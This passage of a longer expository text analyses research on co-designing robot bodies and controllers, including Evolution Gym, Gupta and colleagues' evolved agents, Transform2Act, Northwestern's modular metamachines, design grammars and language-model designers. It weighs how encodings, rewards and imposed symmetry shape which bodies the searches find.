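Most of these experiments rewarded little besides locomotion, but *Evolution Gym* (Bhatia, Jackson and colleagues, 2022) included more than 30 tasks, such as climbing, throwing, catching and carrying. Its robots were flat, like the three-by-three ones Mertan and Cheney later tested in the same simulator, but could have up to 100 blocks.

The search had the usual two levels, with reinforcement learning to train a controller for each body. Bhatia and colleagues compared three methods for the outer search on ten of the tasks, averaging each result over six runs. A simple evolutionary algorithm, which gave each block of a surviving robot a 10 per cent chance of changing, did best overall. Bayesian optimisation did poorly on most tasks. The third method evolved an indirect encoding, a small network that takes a block's coordinates and returns its type.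 It did well at locomotion but badly at the harder tasks of handling objects. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that this encoding favours regular patterns, whereas handling an object may require an irregular part.

When the task was to catch a falling block and carry it forward, the best robots in the first, random generation already had legs and a place to hold the block, and later generations improved both. Robots that had to lift an object out of a hole evolved a gripper with two parallel fingers under the body, although nothing like it stood out in the first generation. Robots that had to cross soft rope bridges evolved a large front foot, which gave them more grip.

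Bhatia and colleagues also designed robots by hand, taking ideas from animals, and trained their controllers by the same method. In every task they compared, at least one of the algorithms produced a better robot, though the margin varied a great deal. One natural-looking, hand-designed carrier did almost as well as the best evolved one. In the climbing task, where a robot has to move up between two walls, none of the animal-like designs got very far because they could not balance gripping the wall with accelerating upwards. The evolved climber had leg-like structures, a long flat back that pressed against the wall, and a hole in the middle of its body that helped it to move. The comparison is fair in how the robots were trained but less fair to human designers, since a few designs by one team are not the best that people could do with these blocks.

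Scientific American's *Evolution Gym Sculpts Novel Robot Bodies and Brains* describes the winning climber differently, as having two arms and two legs and climbing the shaft like an ape. It likens the best carrier to a cross between a puppy and a squishy shopping cart. It says most of the other robots resembled neither an animal nor a device a person would design, and looked more like something a toddler had built with blocks.

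Bhatia and colleagues, however, write that their robots often came to resemble natural creatures. Neither source counted the resemblances, so the disagreement mainly shows how much such judgements depend on the observer. A flat arrangement of coloured squares with four projections may look like an ape to one person and like a back with legs to another. Any estimate of the share of human-like bodies would need a fixed definition of "human-like" and observers who did not know which answer the researchers hoped for.

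The search failed at the hardest tasks. None of the methods designed a robot that could catch a spinning object reliably or lift an object out of a hole, despite the gripper. In another hard task, the robot had to get underneath a beam resting on spaced-out supports and slide it along. Many of the hand-made robots never reached the right position. One evolved robot moved the beam across several supports, but Bhatia and colleagues thought it was far from the best possible. A person would use arms and hands to lift something from a hole, but since the search never solved that task, we can't tell from it whether good solutions have them too.

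### Two, three and four legs

Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, ran what they believed was the largest search of its kind up to then. Their bodies come closer to the human form than any described so far, partly because of the encoding. Every body starts as a sphere, which serves as the head, and gains up to ten cylindrical limbs. Each limb hangs from the head or another limb and must lie entirely below the part it hangs from, and limbs off the midline come in left-right pairs. The encoding therefore guaranteed that every body would have a head on top.

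Mutations can add or delete limbs, change their length, thickness or density, and alter how far and how strongly the joints move. The design space contains about 10^18 different bodies. A run began with 576 random bodies, each with a different arrangement of limbs. The program gave each body a new controller and trained it for five million time steps. It then repeatedly drew four bodies at random, made a mutated copy of the one with the highest score, and trained the copy with a new controller. To keep the population at 576, the program removed the oldest body regardless of its score, so a good design could last only by leaving descendants.

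By the end of a run, the program had trained about 4,000 bodies over an average of ten generations. Each body trained for five million steps, and the total of 20 billion steps took 1,152 processors under 16 hours. The run had still sampled only about four of every million billion possible bodies.

Gupta and colleagues ran evolution three times in each of three environments. On flat ground, a body had to get as far forward as it could. On variable terrain, it had to do the same over hills, steps and rubble that were rearranged for every trial. In the most complex environment, it also had to push a small box across such terrain to a target. Training included a very slight penalty for forceful movements, but the tournaments compared bodies only on their progress at the task.

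The successful bodies had two, three or four legs, with or without arms. On flat ground the limbs tended to be far apart, which gave each its full range of motion. Some of these bodies had a lizard-like gait. Others moved by falling forward, using a single limb attached to the head to break each fall and push the body onward. On rough ground the bodies were longer and lower, and often had two symmetrical limbs instead of the single one, which made them steadier and easier to steer. Bodies that had to move a box developed arms that reached forward like pincers or claws and guided the box between them.

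A two-legged body with arms and a head on top has most of the parts in the definition of human-like form, but it may not hold its trunk upright and walk on its legs. A creature that keeps pitching forward onto a limb attached to its head does not. Stanford HAI's *How Bodies Get Smarts* (2021), the university's own summary of the research, calls the creatures arthropod-like. Gupta and colleagues do not report how many of the bodies had two legs and arms, so one cannot calculate the human-like share even under a generous definition.

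The legs were due in good part to a rule that ended a trial if the head dropped below half its original height, which the program treated as a fall. Gupta and colleagues found that without this rule, almost all the bodies would immediately drop to the ground and move like snakes. Sims had let his creatures collapse before he began to measure them, which put upright bodies at a disadvantage, whereas this rule favoured bodies that stayed up. Neither rule concerns appearance, but both strongly influenced which kinds of body could succeed.

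The variety of bodies also depended on the method of selection. When a whole population competes at once, one design and its close relatives usually take over. Small tournaments and removal by age put less pressure on weaker designs, and between 15 and 20 of the original family lines typically survived to the end of a run. Some had started with unimpressive scores and improved through later mutations. These lines are better evidence than Sims's gallery that the objective does not determine the body, because they went through the same competition and Gupta and colleagues recorded their scores. But the surviving lines were not equally good, and a search that applied more pressure would have kept fewer of them.

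### Bodies that make learning easier

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a body that evolved for one task would also help with others. They took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained new controllers for them on eight further tasks. Four tested agility: running back and forth between two points, reaching a random target, weaving through obstacles, and exploring as much of an arena as possible. Two tested stability, with the body climbing out of a hilly bowl in one and travelling up a slope in the other. Of the last two, one required pushing a box up a slope and the other required moving a ball to a target. Because every controller was trained from scratch, any difference in the results came from the bodies.

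Bodies from the box-moving environment did better than bodies from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. Bodies from variable terrain beat the flat-ground bodies on five of the six tests of agility and stability, and did about as well on the tasks with the box and the ball. When Gupta and colleagues cut training to one million steps, the bodies from the harder environments gained a larger advantage. They conclude that complex environments produce bodies that are better at learning in general. But some of the tests were close to what those bodies had evolved to do. A body that evolved to push a box over hills has a clear advantage at pushing one up a slope. The better results on flat-ground tasks such as running between two points support the conclusion more strongly.

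Later generations of bodies also learned faster. Gupta and colleagues traced the ancestry of the 100 best bodies in each environment and measured how much training each generation needed to reach a fixed score. The average amount of training halved within ten generations. In one family line on flat ground, the eighth-generation body matched its first-generation ancestor's final score in a fifth of the time and finished with twice that score.

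This is a form of the Baldwin effect. In the late nineteenth century, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that behaviour which early generations have to learn can gradually become instinctive in their descendants. Offspring don't inherit what their parents have learned, but if learning takes a lot of time or energy, natural selection favours individuals who need less of it. In the simulations, each new body began with a random controller, so a child could inherit no skill from its parent, only a body that was easier to control.

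Surprisingly, the tournaments did not reward fast learning. They compared scores only at the end of training, and Gupta and colleagues say most bodies had stopped improving by then. So limited training time, the problem Song and colleagues describe, does not by itself explain the result. The same physical properties seem to have produced both fast learning and high final scores.

Gupta and colleagues examined two such properties. One was the energy that a body spent for its weight and the reward it earned:

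cost of work = E / (M × g × r),

where E is the energy, M the body's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and r the reward. This cost fell over the generations, although the tournaments took no account of energy. At any given generation, the more efficient bodies also tended to score higher and learn faster. The other property was passive stability. The team placed a body on the ground with no control at all, waited 400 time steps, and checked whether its head was still above half its original height. The proportion of bodies that passed rose as evolution went on, and was higher on rough terrain than on flat.

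Gupta and colleagues suggest that some bodies let gravity and contact with the ground produce part of the movement, which leaves the controller less to learn. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on correlations. They did not, for example, make a body less stable while keeping everything else the same and measure the effect on learning. The rise in stability is also less surprising than the rise in efficiency, because the stability test used the same threshold as the rule that ended a trial after a fall. A body that stayed up by itself had more time to earn reward.

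Selection of this kind probably works against the human form. A person whose muscles go slack falls over, so a human-like body would fail the stability test. An upright body on two legs also has to learn to balance before it can make much progress, while a low, wide one can move almost at once. With a fixed amount of training, a human-like body would tend to score lower, though a better learning algorithm could narrow the gap.

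Later researchers have looked for ways to reuse controllers trained on earlier bodies instead of training each one from scratch. Gupta and colleagues suggested passing controllers from parent to child using graph neural networks, which treat a body as a set of connected parts and can therefore fit bodies of different shapes. *Evolving Embodied Intelligence* (2026) applies such networks to the co-design of soft robots.

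## Bodies found by learning and other guided search

An evolutionary algorithm changes bodies at random, for example by deleting a limb or lengthening a block, and uses their scores only to decide which bodies to keep. Guided searches also use the results of earlier trials to decide what to change next. In principle they need fewer trials, which matters a great deal when each trial requires training a controller. They also help test whether evolved bodies look strange only because mutation is random. If so, guided searches should find more familiar shapes.

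### Body dimensions as learnable numbers

The simplest approach keeps the layout of an existing robot and learns its measurements along with the settings of its controller. *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (Ha, 2018) did this with simulated robots that are standard test cases. One of them, the Ant, has four legs of three parts each. Three numbers describe each part, two for how far it extends and one for its thickness, so the body adds 36 numbers to those in the controller. Ha let each body measurement vary by up to 75 per cent from its original value.

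The search stores a mean and a spread for every number, whether it belongs to the neural network or to a shin. In each round it draws 192 complete sets of numbers, runs each set 16 times and averages the reward. It then shifts each mean in proportion to

average of R × (w − μ) / σ²,

where μ and σ are the mean and spread of that number, w is the value drawn in one set, and R is the reward that the set earned. Suppose the sets with longer-than-average shins tend to earn more. Then w − μ is positive where R is large, and the mean shin length goes up. The reward therefore changes the body in exactly the way that it changes the controller.

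In a run that Ha describes in detail, eleven of the Ant's twelve leg parts grew longer and all twelve became much thinner, most of them shrinking to between a quarter and two fifths of their original radius. The original Ant was symmetrical, but the new one had larger rear legs. Its average score rose from 3,447 to 5,789. Over ten independent runs the average rose from 3,139 to 5,267, so the improvement was not limited to one run.

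Ha's other test robot is a head on two legs that moves through a two-dimensional world. On gentle ground, the original body learned a sort of skip and scored 347. With learnable legs, the robot hopped, using them as springs, and scored 359 with a third of the original leg area. Other runs produced legs of different proportions, including one with a short, thick lower rear leg, yet all ten scores fell between 352 and 359. The near-optimal set for this task therefore contains a range of shapes even when the margin is small.

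Ha then multiplied the reward by a factor that grew as the legs got smaller. Gentle ground left leg size almost completely open, and the legs shrank to 8 per cent of their original area. The robot still scored 323 without the bonus, above the 300 that counts as solving the task. A harder course with hills, obstacles and pits narrowed the choice, and the robot needed legs with 27 per cent of the original area.

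Both versions of this robot keep two legs because the search cannot add a third. Ha acknowledges that the method can only improve the properties of an existing design and cannot find a new layout, so its two-legged results are not evidence that walking favours two legs.

### A policy that builds the body before moving it

*Transform2Act* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2021) lets learning change the layout as well, by making construction of the body part of the robot's task. Each trial starts from a simple skeleton. At each step, a neural network chooses for every joint whether to add a new joint to it, delete it or leave it alone. It can delete a joint only if no other joints branch from it. After a set number of steps, the network adjusts the length and size of the bones and the strength of the motors. The body then stays fixed for the rest of the trial while another part of the same policy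 network moves it, and the policy receives reward for forward speed.

The steps that build the body receive no reward of their own. Reinforcement learning credits an action for the reward that follows it, so adding a joint becomes more likely if the finished body runs fast. An evolutionary algorithm also keeps fast bodies, but its mutations remain random. Here the network learns which changes tend to increase the reward and uses that to choose the next design.

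Yuan and colleagues tried the method on four tasks. For running in two dimensions, it produced a body like a giraffe's. They say the long neck adds forward momentum and helps the robot balance as it leaps. For running in three dimensions, it produced a roughly symmetrical spider with long legs. The swimmer resembled a squid and pushed itself along with many tentacles. The body for crossing gaps looked like the Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot that is another standard test case. Three comparison methods, which evolved their bodies or generated them at random, scored much lower with the same amount of simulation.

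None of the four bodies looked human, but most looked like some animal to the researchers who named them. As with Evolution Gym, nobody asked observers who didn't know the experiment's purpose. Still, the comparison suggests that a search that learns from its trials need not produce odder bodies than random mutation does. A weak search can leave useless or badly placed parts that a stronger one would have removed.

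The network was also biased toward symmetrical bodies, because it applied the same rule to every joint and so tended to make similar changes to joints in similar positions. Yuan and colleagues added a small network for each position in the skeleton, which allowed the front and back legs, for example, to differ. When they removed these extra networks, the bodies became overly symmetrical and performed worse. Both versions had the same objective, so the difference in appearance came from the network's design.

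Credit for a building decision is hard to assign because most of the reward comes much later, after hundreds of movements that could also explain it. *BodyGen*, which likewise has a building stage followed by a movement stage, includes a correction meant to balance the credit between the two stages. It learned faster and reached higher final scores than earlier methods, though only in simulation. Its search also leaves out the robot's senses, so it can't add an eye or a whisker to a body.

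### One controller for many bodies

Training a separate controller for every body wastes experience. If an evolutionary algorithm divides 100,000 simulated steps evenly among the 20 bodies in a generation, each controller learns from only 5,000 steps, and that experience is lost when the algorithm discards the body. Yuan and colleagues instead use a single policy for all the bodies, so it can learn from all 100,000 steps. The policy is built on a graph neural network, which lets it apply what it has learned about a knee in one body to a similar joint in another.

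A shared controller provides a usable score for a new body much sooner, although it does not by itself show how to change the body. This should make a promising body less likely to fail its first test because its controller suits its parent. It may also introduce another bias, since a body unlike those the controller was trained on will probably move badly at first. The search could then favour bodies that resemble earlier ones, even if a very different body would eventually do better.

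A learned prediction of reward can guide the changes more directly. Many reinforcement learning methods train a second network, called a value function, to estimate how much reward is still to come. The value function in *Transform2Act* does this even while the body is being built. Yuan and colleagues also describe a method that Luck, Ben Amor and Calandra published in 2020, in which the value function takes the design as an input. The search can then look for designs with high predicted value without testing every one in the simulator.

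Because a neural network is a smooth formula, a program can also calculate how its prediction V would respond to a slight change in any body dimension d. It can then update each dimension by the rule

new d = old d + step size × ∂V/∂d.

∂V/∂d is the slope of the predicted reward with respect to that dimension, called a value gradient. If lengthening the shin by a millimetre would raise the predicted reward, the shin gets longer. But the prediction may be wrong, and the search can drift towards bodies whose reward the network overestimates because its training data included no similar bodies. Testing the new bodies in the simulator and retraining the network on the results reduces the error, but uses some of the computation that the prediction saved.

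### Following the slope through a simulator

A differentiable simulator calculates slopes without a learned prediction. It records every step of the simulation, then works backwards through them to find how a small change in each part of the body would have altered the distance covered. For a body with 1,000 adjustable parts, this gives all the slopes from a single run, while estimating them by changing one part at a time would take about 1,000 runs.

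David Matthews, Sam Kriegman, Josh Bongard and colleagues used this approach in 2023 to design soft robots that walk on a flat surface. Bongard, a computer scientist at the University of Vermont, told the university's news service that the program produces a working design within 30 seconds on an ordinary laptop. He contrasted this with running a program for two weeks on a supercomputer. He did not compare two methods on the same task, so the contrast gives only a rough sense of the time saved.

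Popular Science's *AI design for a ‘walking’ robot is a squishy purple glob* describes the results as purple blobs with several leglike parts, and quotes Kriegman saying they look "nothing like any animal that has ever walked the earth". The team built one, and it walked. The search followed calculated gradients instead of random mutations, so mutation cannot explain why these bodies look odd. Their soft material may be part of the reason, because a body without bones or hinged joints has few ways to resemble a familiar animal.

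Search by gradient can get stuck, a problem that random variation partly avoids. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the present body. If every small change makes the body worse, the search stops, even if a very different body would walk twice as fast. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting shape. *These robots are born to run — and never die*, Northwestern University's March 2026 press release about the next machines from Kriegman's laboratory, says that the earlier robots could only walk across a table. Kriegman adds in the release that they could not sense their own bodies.

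### The legged metamachines

The newer machines are the modular robots described at the start, which their designers call legged metamachines. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study on 6 March, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026). The retitled preprint, *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025), explains each stage of the search in detail.

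The estimate of how many bodies are possible comes from adding one module at a time. A single module has 18 docks, and every connection uses up two, one on each side. A body of N modules has N − 1 connections, so the number of free docks is

18N − 2(N − 1) = 16N + 2.

A new module can attach to any of these by any of its own 18 docks, at any of three angles. That makes (16N + 2) × 18 × 3 ways to add it, or roughly 864N. But the modules are identical, and any of the N + 1 in the enlarged body could have been the last to arrive, so this method counts each body about N + 1 times. If M bodies are possible with N modules, then about

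M × 864N / (N + 1)

are possible with N + 1. Starting from one module and applying the rule repeatedly gives 864^(N−1)/N. For two modules the formula gives 432, close to the exact count of 435. It gives about 249,000 for three modules, 161 million for four and 1.1 × 10^11 for five. These larger figures are rough, since the formula ignores collisions between modules and some symmetries.

Nobody could train a controller for each of a hundred billion bodies, so Yu and colleagues first made the space easier to search by generating 500,000 random bodies of two to five modules, leaving out any whose parts collided. If about a quarter of these had five modules, the sample contained roughly one in every 900,000 possible five-module bodies.

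They used this sample to train the network that compresses each body into eight numbers. It is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The first converts the list of connections, written as 304 zeros and ones, into the eight numbers, and the second is trained to rebuild the list from them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the eight numbers close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, which discourages large gaps in the space. After training, the second network can turn any eight numbers into a body. If it produces an impossible connection, such as two modules on the same dock, the program substitutes the nearest valid one.

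The program searches for good bodies in this eight-number space. The statistical model behind the Bayesian optimisation also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, so the program can pick a point that looks promising or little explored. It turns that point into a body, tries random starting poses and keeps a good one, then trains a controller from scratch. The body's score is the average reward over the last tenth of the training trials, and the program adds this score to the statistical model. Several computers test bodies in parallel, and the program steers them away from points close to those still being tested.

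### What the metamachines' reward asked for

The largest term in the reward compares the robot's forward speed v, in metres per second, with a target of 0.6:

exp(−(0.6 − v)² / 0.15).

A robot that moves at the target speed scores 1 on this term. It scores 0.55 at half that speed and also at 0.9 metres per second, because the term penalises overshooting as much as falling short. Nothing in this reward favours the fastest possible body, although the press release describes robots that were "born to run". Smaller terms reward walking straight and penalise, among other things, contact between the ground and a module's central ball.

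A robot that stands still also earns a reward of about 0.27 out of a possible 1. Its speed term is only 0.09, but it never turns, so it gets the full reward for keeping straight, and the weights are 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for straightness. Yu and colleagues found that training could get stuck at standing still. They kept the weight on straightness low at first so that a body would learn to move, then doubled it later to make the body move straight.

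### Three machines built and tested

Yu and colleagues built three metamachines, with three, four and five modules. Northwestern University compares the metamachines' movements to a seal's undulation, a lizard's bounding and a kangaroo's spring. Each module served as a leg, a spine or a tail, depending on its place in the body. None of the machines has a human form or the standard layout of a robot dog.

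Before building the machines, the team prepared the controllers for the differences between simulation and reality by varying the ground's friction and the robot's mass during training. They started with a narrow range, then moved to a wider range of masses and more slippery ground. Starting with the wide range could lead a robot to learn not to move at all. The team also trained separate controllers that turn an overturned robot upright or make it jump and spin.

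The team put the finished controllers on the real robots without further training. Outdoors, the machines travelled over sand, mud, grass, tree roots, gravel and bricks. They had no cameras, and their controllers used only internal measurements such as tilt, rotation and joint angles. When the team flipped each machine over with a wooden plank, it turned itself upright and walked on. Each module carries a computer powerful enough to run a controller, but in these experiments a separate computer calculated the commands and sent them by WiFi 20 times a second.

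On a flat surface, the machines ranked in the same order of speed as they had in simulation. For a design search, this matters more than matching the exact speeds, because the search only has to pick the better body. But with so few machines, the rankings could match by chance, and Yu and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on rough ground. The outdoor tests show that the bodies can cope with such terrain, but the best body on a flat floor may not be the best on tree roots.

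The team's test of their compressed space gives stronger evidence about the search itself. They ran the search six times in the eight-number space and six times directly on the uncompressed list of connections. The runs in the compressed space found significantly better bodies on average (p < 0.01). All twelve runs found a body that scored higher than the team's hand-designed five-module quadruped with a torso and four legs.

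Yu and colleagues could not find that quadruped anywhere in the compressed space. When they passed it through the two networks, the output had its front legs further along the spine, an extra spine module and only one hind leg. So the six searches in this space probably could not have returned the most familiar body available, however well it scored, and their lack of a dog-like result is weak evidence against dog-like bodies. The six uncompressed searches are more informative, because they could have returned the quadruped but found something that scored higher. However, they beat only one hand-made design, and a different four-legged layout might have done better.

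### Where the press accounts differ from the study

Northwestern University says the team used an evolutionary algorithm, which kept the best designs, discarded the weak and bred new ones by combining or mutating them. In the release, Kriegman describes it as a simulation of "the Darwinian process of mutation and selection". The manuscript dated 27 February 2026, a week before publication, has the same title as the journal article but describes Bayesian optimisation instead. In that procedure, a statistical model uses all the earlier scores to propose each new body, rather than combining or mutating earlier ones. This can be called evolution in a loose sense, since good results influence later designs. But the press account also leaves out the compression into eight numbers, which strongly influenced which bodies the search could reach.

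The release also says that the team assembled the best three-, four- and five-legged designs, but the three-module machine ranked at the 95th percentile. It came from runs in which the researchers, inspired by legged animals, had favoured tall, symmetrical bodies. They discarded any body in which more than one module, apart from the central one, lacked a partner. With three modules, that rule leaves only a torso and one pair of legs. The search determined how the legs were attached, but the researchers had imposed the pairing. The four-module and five-module machines came from runs without this rule, so they better show what the search produces when symmetry isn't imposed.

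The robots that lost limbs in simulation and kept moving were all versions of the researchers' hand-designed quadruped, which the twelve searches outscored. Live Science's *AI compressed billions of years of evolution into seconds* calls them "various configurations," but none of the three bodies from the search took part in the amputation tests.

Those tests used one controller for many bodies. Yu and colleagues first trained separate controllers for the intact quadruped and for several damaged versions, such as one without its hind legs and one reduced to a single module. They recorded about 360 million time steps of these robots moving. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to reproduce the right movements for each body. It computes the next command from the last 60 time steps of sensor readings and commands.

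In the tests, a simulated limb broke at a random point not seen in training. In most cases, the new controller moved the remaining body further than the quadruped's original controller did. It also did better in almost all tests with combinations of missing limbs it had not been trained on, or with an attached limb whose motor had failed. This is good evidence that training on damaged bodies helps a modular robot keep moving. The tests used only one body, which had four legs and a familiar layout, so they do not show that unusual bodies survive damage better than familiar ones.

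### What it costs to change the body

A team that wants a robot to perform better can also keep the body fixed and use all its computing time to improve the controller. The nested search looks computationally demanding by comparison. Yuan and colleagues note that training a controller for one design can take up to several days. At three days each, 100 designs would take 300 days on a single machine. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

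Devoting all of that to one body would rarely be worthwhile either. Once training has brought a body close to the ceiling in Song and colleagues' model, more training adds almost nothing to its score on that task, though it could teach the robot other skills or make it more reliable. Only a different body can have a higher ceiling. Co-design is therefore worthwhile when the current body is what limits performance and the search has a reasonable chance of finding a better one.

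Small changes to a body can save computation. On the difficult course in Ha's experiment, the robot took 40 hours to solve the task on a 96-processor machine with fixed legs, but only 12 with learnable legs. The legs added just eight numbers to the controller's 2,800 or so, which hardly enlarged the search, and the better legs made walking easier to learn. Yuan and colleagues found something similar when they started from standard robots and let their method adjust only the dimensions. It learned faster than a controller for the unchanged body and scored higher after 50 million training steps.

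Searching over whole layouts is harder to justify from the published comparisons. The bodies that Yu and colleagues found beat their quadruped, but each search trained controllers for many candidates before finding its winner. A fair test would give a team of engineers the same computation to refine the quadruped, including its proportions and starting pose. Without that test, the result shows that better bodies exist in the design space, but not that searching for them was the most efficient way to improve the robot.

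Simulated savings also leave out the cost of building. Ha kept the motors and material density constant while the Ant's legs became longer and, in places, only a quarter as thick. The simulation did not check whether such legs would snap, and Ha suggests that designers could add material strength and safety margins to the objective. The metamachines avoid part of this problem because every body uses the same printed module, so a new design needs only a few bolts rather than new parts. But every limb must be one of these half-metre modules, which turn around a single axis. For an ordinary robot already in production, a software update can deliver a better controller to every existing copy, whereas a better body requires new parts, new tests and usually a new controller.

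## How designers' choices and physics make bodies recur

Some kinds of body recur. Snakes appeared in Sims's simulations, in Taylor and Massey's version for ordinary PCs, and in Miconi and Channon's, whose encoding had no built-in way to repeat a segment. If neither the objective nor anything else narrowed the choice of body, different teams' searches should produce similar bodies less often than they do.

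Convergence means that independent searches arrive at similar bodies. It can happen because the designers built a shape into the encoding, because the task and the laws of physics allow few other good bodies, or because searches tend to stop at the bodies that are easiest to find. Researchers can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If the shape comes from the encoding, it should disappear when researchers use a different encoding for the same task. If the task requires the shape, it should survive a new encoding but change with the task. If the search stopped too soon, a longer or better search of the same design space should find a different body with a higher score.

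### The same question in biology

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in British Columbia a little over 500 million years old, held more basic body plans than exist today. Nobody looking at those animals at the time, he thought, could have picked the few whose descendants would survive. He imagined rewinding the tape of life to that point and replaying it. Small early accidents would change the outcome, almost certainly to one without humans. The four limbs of land vertebrates fit this view. People have two arms and two legs because the fish they descend from had two pairs of fins, while insects, with a different ancestry, have six legs.

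Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Life's Solution* (2003). He collected cases in which distantly related lineages reached the same design, such as the camera-like eyes of vertebrates and octopuses. He argued that evolution can take many routes but reaches only a few workable designs, so a second run would produce much the same kinds of creature, including one with something like human intelligence.

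Applied to robots, Gould's view predicts that repeated runs from the same starting population will end in different bodies, depending on which mutations happened to come first. Conway Morris's view predicts that even runs from different starting points will end in the same few bodies. Which view the results support also depends on how much detail one compares. If two runs produce four-legged bodies with different knees, the shared number of legs supports Conway Morris, but the difference in knees supports Gould.

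Biologists have only one history of life to study, and the lineages in it are not fully independent. The gene *Pax6*, for example, helps to build eyes in both mice and fruit flies, so animals that evolved eyes separately still used some of the same genes. In robot-search terms, they shared part of an encoding. A robot researcher can repeat the search as often as computing resources allow, and can also replace the encoding.

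### Symmetry that designers impose

Left-right symmetry is a common inductive bias in these searches. Gupta and colleagues allowed limbs off the midline only in matching pairs, so none of their runs could have produced a lopsided set of legs. *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (2026) describes modular robots whose left and right sides are identical because the researchers wanted them "to resemble real-life creatures more". *Integrating Sample Inheritance into Bayesian Optimization for Evolutionary Robotics* (2026) applies the same rule and adds the practical reason that symmetry leaves fewer bodies to search. The robots can also move matching left and right joints in alternation, an option the researchers added to encourage a walking-like pattern.

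Appearance therefore influenced these bodies even though the objective did not reward it, because the designers applied their preference before the search began. People who later remark on how lifelike the robots look are partly noticing that preference.

Designers have a strong practical reason to use symmetry and repeated parts, because these leave far fewer possible bodies to search. *Diversity-based Design Assist for Large Legged Robots* (2020) counts the numbers needed to describe a six-legged robot with three links in each leg. Describing every part separately takes 222. The researchers mirrored one side onto the other, gave all the links of a leg the same thickness, and let the legs differ from one another only in a few regular ways. This cut the total to 50, however many legs the robot has. If each number could take just ten values, the design space would shrink from 10^222 bodies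 to 10^50. The smaller space is far easier to search, but it excludes robots with one oversized leg on the left.

Imposed symmetry may also make the resulting bodies less varied. *A Minimal Developmental Model Can Increase Evolvability in Soft Robots* (2017) reports that a mirrored, block-by-block encoding produced a much smaller range of shapes than earlier work with similar robots. But the mirroring may not be the main cause, since the program in that experiment resized a fixed set of blocks, while the earlier programs chose which blocks to include.

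### Grammars that keep designs buildable

A grammar restricts bodies more thoroughly. It starts with a placeholder and applies rules that replace placeholders with physical parts or more placeholders, until only parts remain. In *RoboGrammar*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues wrote such a grammar for walking robots because most ways of connecting parts make no sense. They based its main rules on arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and lobsters. A body is a chain of segments, and each segment can carry one pair of identical legs. Only the optional limbs at the head and tail can break the symmetry.

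Zhao says in MIT News' *Computer-aided creativity in robot design* that these rules were enough to describe familiar forms such as four-legged animals as well as arthropods. The grammar generated hundreds of thousands of designs, including some that looked vaguely like a racing car, a spider or "a person doing a push-up". The last has a person's four limbs but not the upright trunk.

Zhao and colleagues note that Sims's graphs also encoded symmetry and repetition, which they believe led to more biologically plausible forms. Both Sims's encoding and RoboGrammar's make a segmented body with paired legs easy to reach, so if a creature from one and a robot from the other share that layout, the similarity is weak evidence that walking requires it.

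Debnath and Choudhury (2026), in *PĀŅINI*, measured how much a grammar's restrictions help. Their grammar describes robots with two to eight legs and one to three segments per leg. It spaces the legs evenly around the torso, with deviations of up to 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees). Every body it generated was structurally valid, meaning the simulator could load and run it. Methods that edited designs without regard to structure produced valid bodies between 0 and 82 per cent of the time.

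The advantage was clearest when the limbs had to meet several requirements at once, such as balance, a large enough area of support, and enough distance between the feet. In one such test, coordinated limb placement kept 95 per cent of altered designs feasible, compared with 55 per cent for a method that only kept each number within a sensible range. For eight-legged robots built from scratch, choosing each limb at random produced no feasible body in 6,000 attempts, while the grammar succeeded in 13.1 per cent of attempts under the loosest requirements and 1.0 per cent under the tightest.

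Debnath and Choudhury then checked which part of the grammar was responsible. They wrote a simple generator without a grammar that placed the legs in the same coordinated way, and it did about as well. At the easiest of three levels, 87 of its 400 bodies passed, against 94 of the grammar's. When they randomised the leg angles, only 42 passed. So the success came mainly from the evenly spaced legs, which the designers had chosen in advance, as the ST5 engineers had chosen their antenna's symmetry.

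A higher chance of building a valid robot did not improve performance. Over 24 runs, Debnath and Choudhury's search reached an average score of 0.411 and a strong general-purpose method reached 0.397, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But both searched bodies from the same grammar, so this comparison cannot show whether the layout rule excludes better robots. In a smaller, eight-run test, a method that edited the design files directly found bodies that scored 0.769 on average, compared with 0.351 for the grammar. With so few runs, that difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.23).

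The standard version of the grammar applies one set of dimensions to every limb, so it cannot make arms that differ from legs. The absence of a human-like robot from its results is therefore no evidence of how well one would have performed.

### Language models as designers

If an engineer's habits can enter a search through hand-written rules, they could also enter through a language model trained on human writing. RoboMorph (2024) uses a language model to propose robots described in a grammar, and uses the results of earlier designs to improve later ones. LASeR (2025) works with soft robots made of blocks. Song and colleagues describe giving the model bodies that have scored well and having it generate similar ones.

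The evidence so far does not show that language models bring human habits into robot design, as they might by proposing a cheetah or a robot dog when asked for a fast robot because people write about those. Song and colleagues did find less variety among LASeR's high-scoring bodies than among those from their own method, a simple evolutionary algorithm that adjusts how long each controller trains. But they also found less variety with MorphVAE, which learns only from the best bodies in the current search and not from human designs. Imitating earlier successes is therefore enough to explain the lack of variety.

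Debnath and Choudhury compared 30 methods, including a search guided by a language model. That search scored somewhat below their own method, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the number of comparisons. The scores measure how well the bodies performed, not whether they looked familiar.

A direct test would be to ask a language model for designs before showing it any scores. One prompt would use words such as "leg", "head" and "walk", and another would use arbitrary codes for the same parts and describe the task only in terms of forces and distances. If the worded prompt produced many more designs resembling dogs and people than both the coded prompt and random sampling, the model would be reproducing human design habits. The effect probably depends on the format, because a robot written as a five-by-five grid of numbers gives the model much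 less to recognise than one written as a torso with limbs.

### Symmetry that evolves by itself

When no rule imposes symmetry, researchers can measure how much of it evolves. *Evolving soft locomotion in aquatic and terrestrial environments* (2017) provides a method for soft robots. The program cuts the body into slices along each of three axes. It checks each slice for four kinds of mirror symmetry and two kinds of repetition, and combines the results into one value per axis. The overall score is

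G = (s_x + s_y + s_z) / 3,

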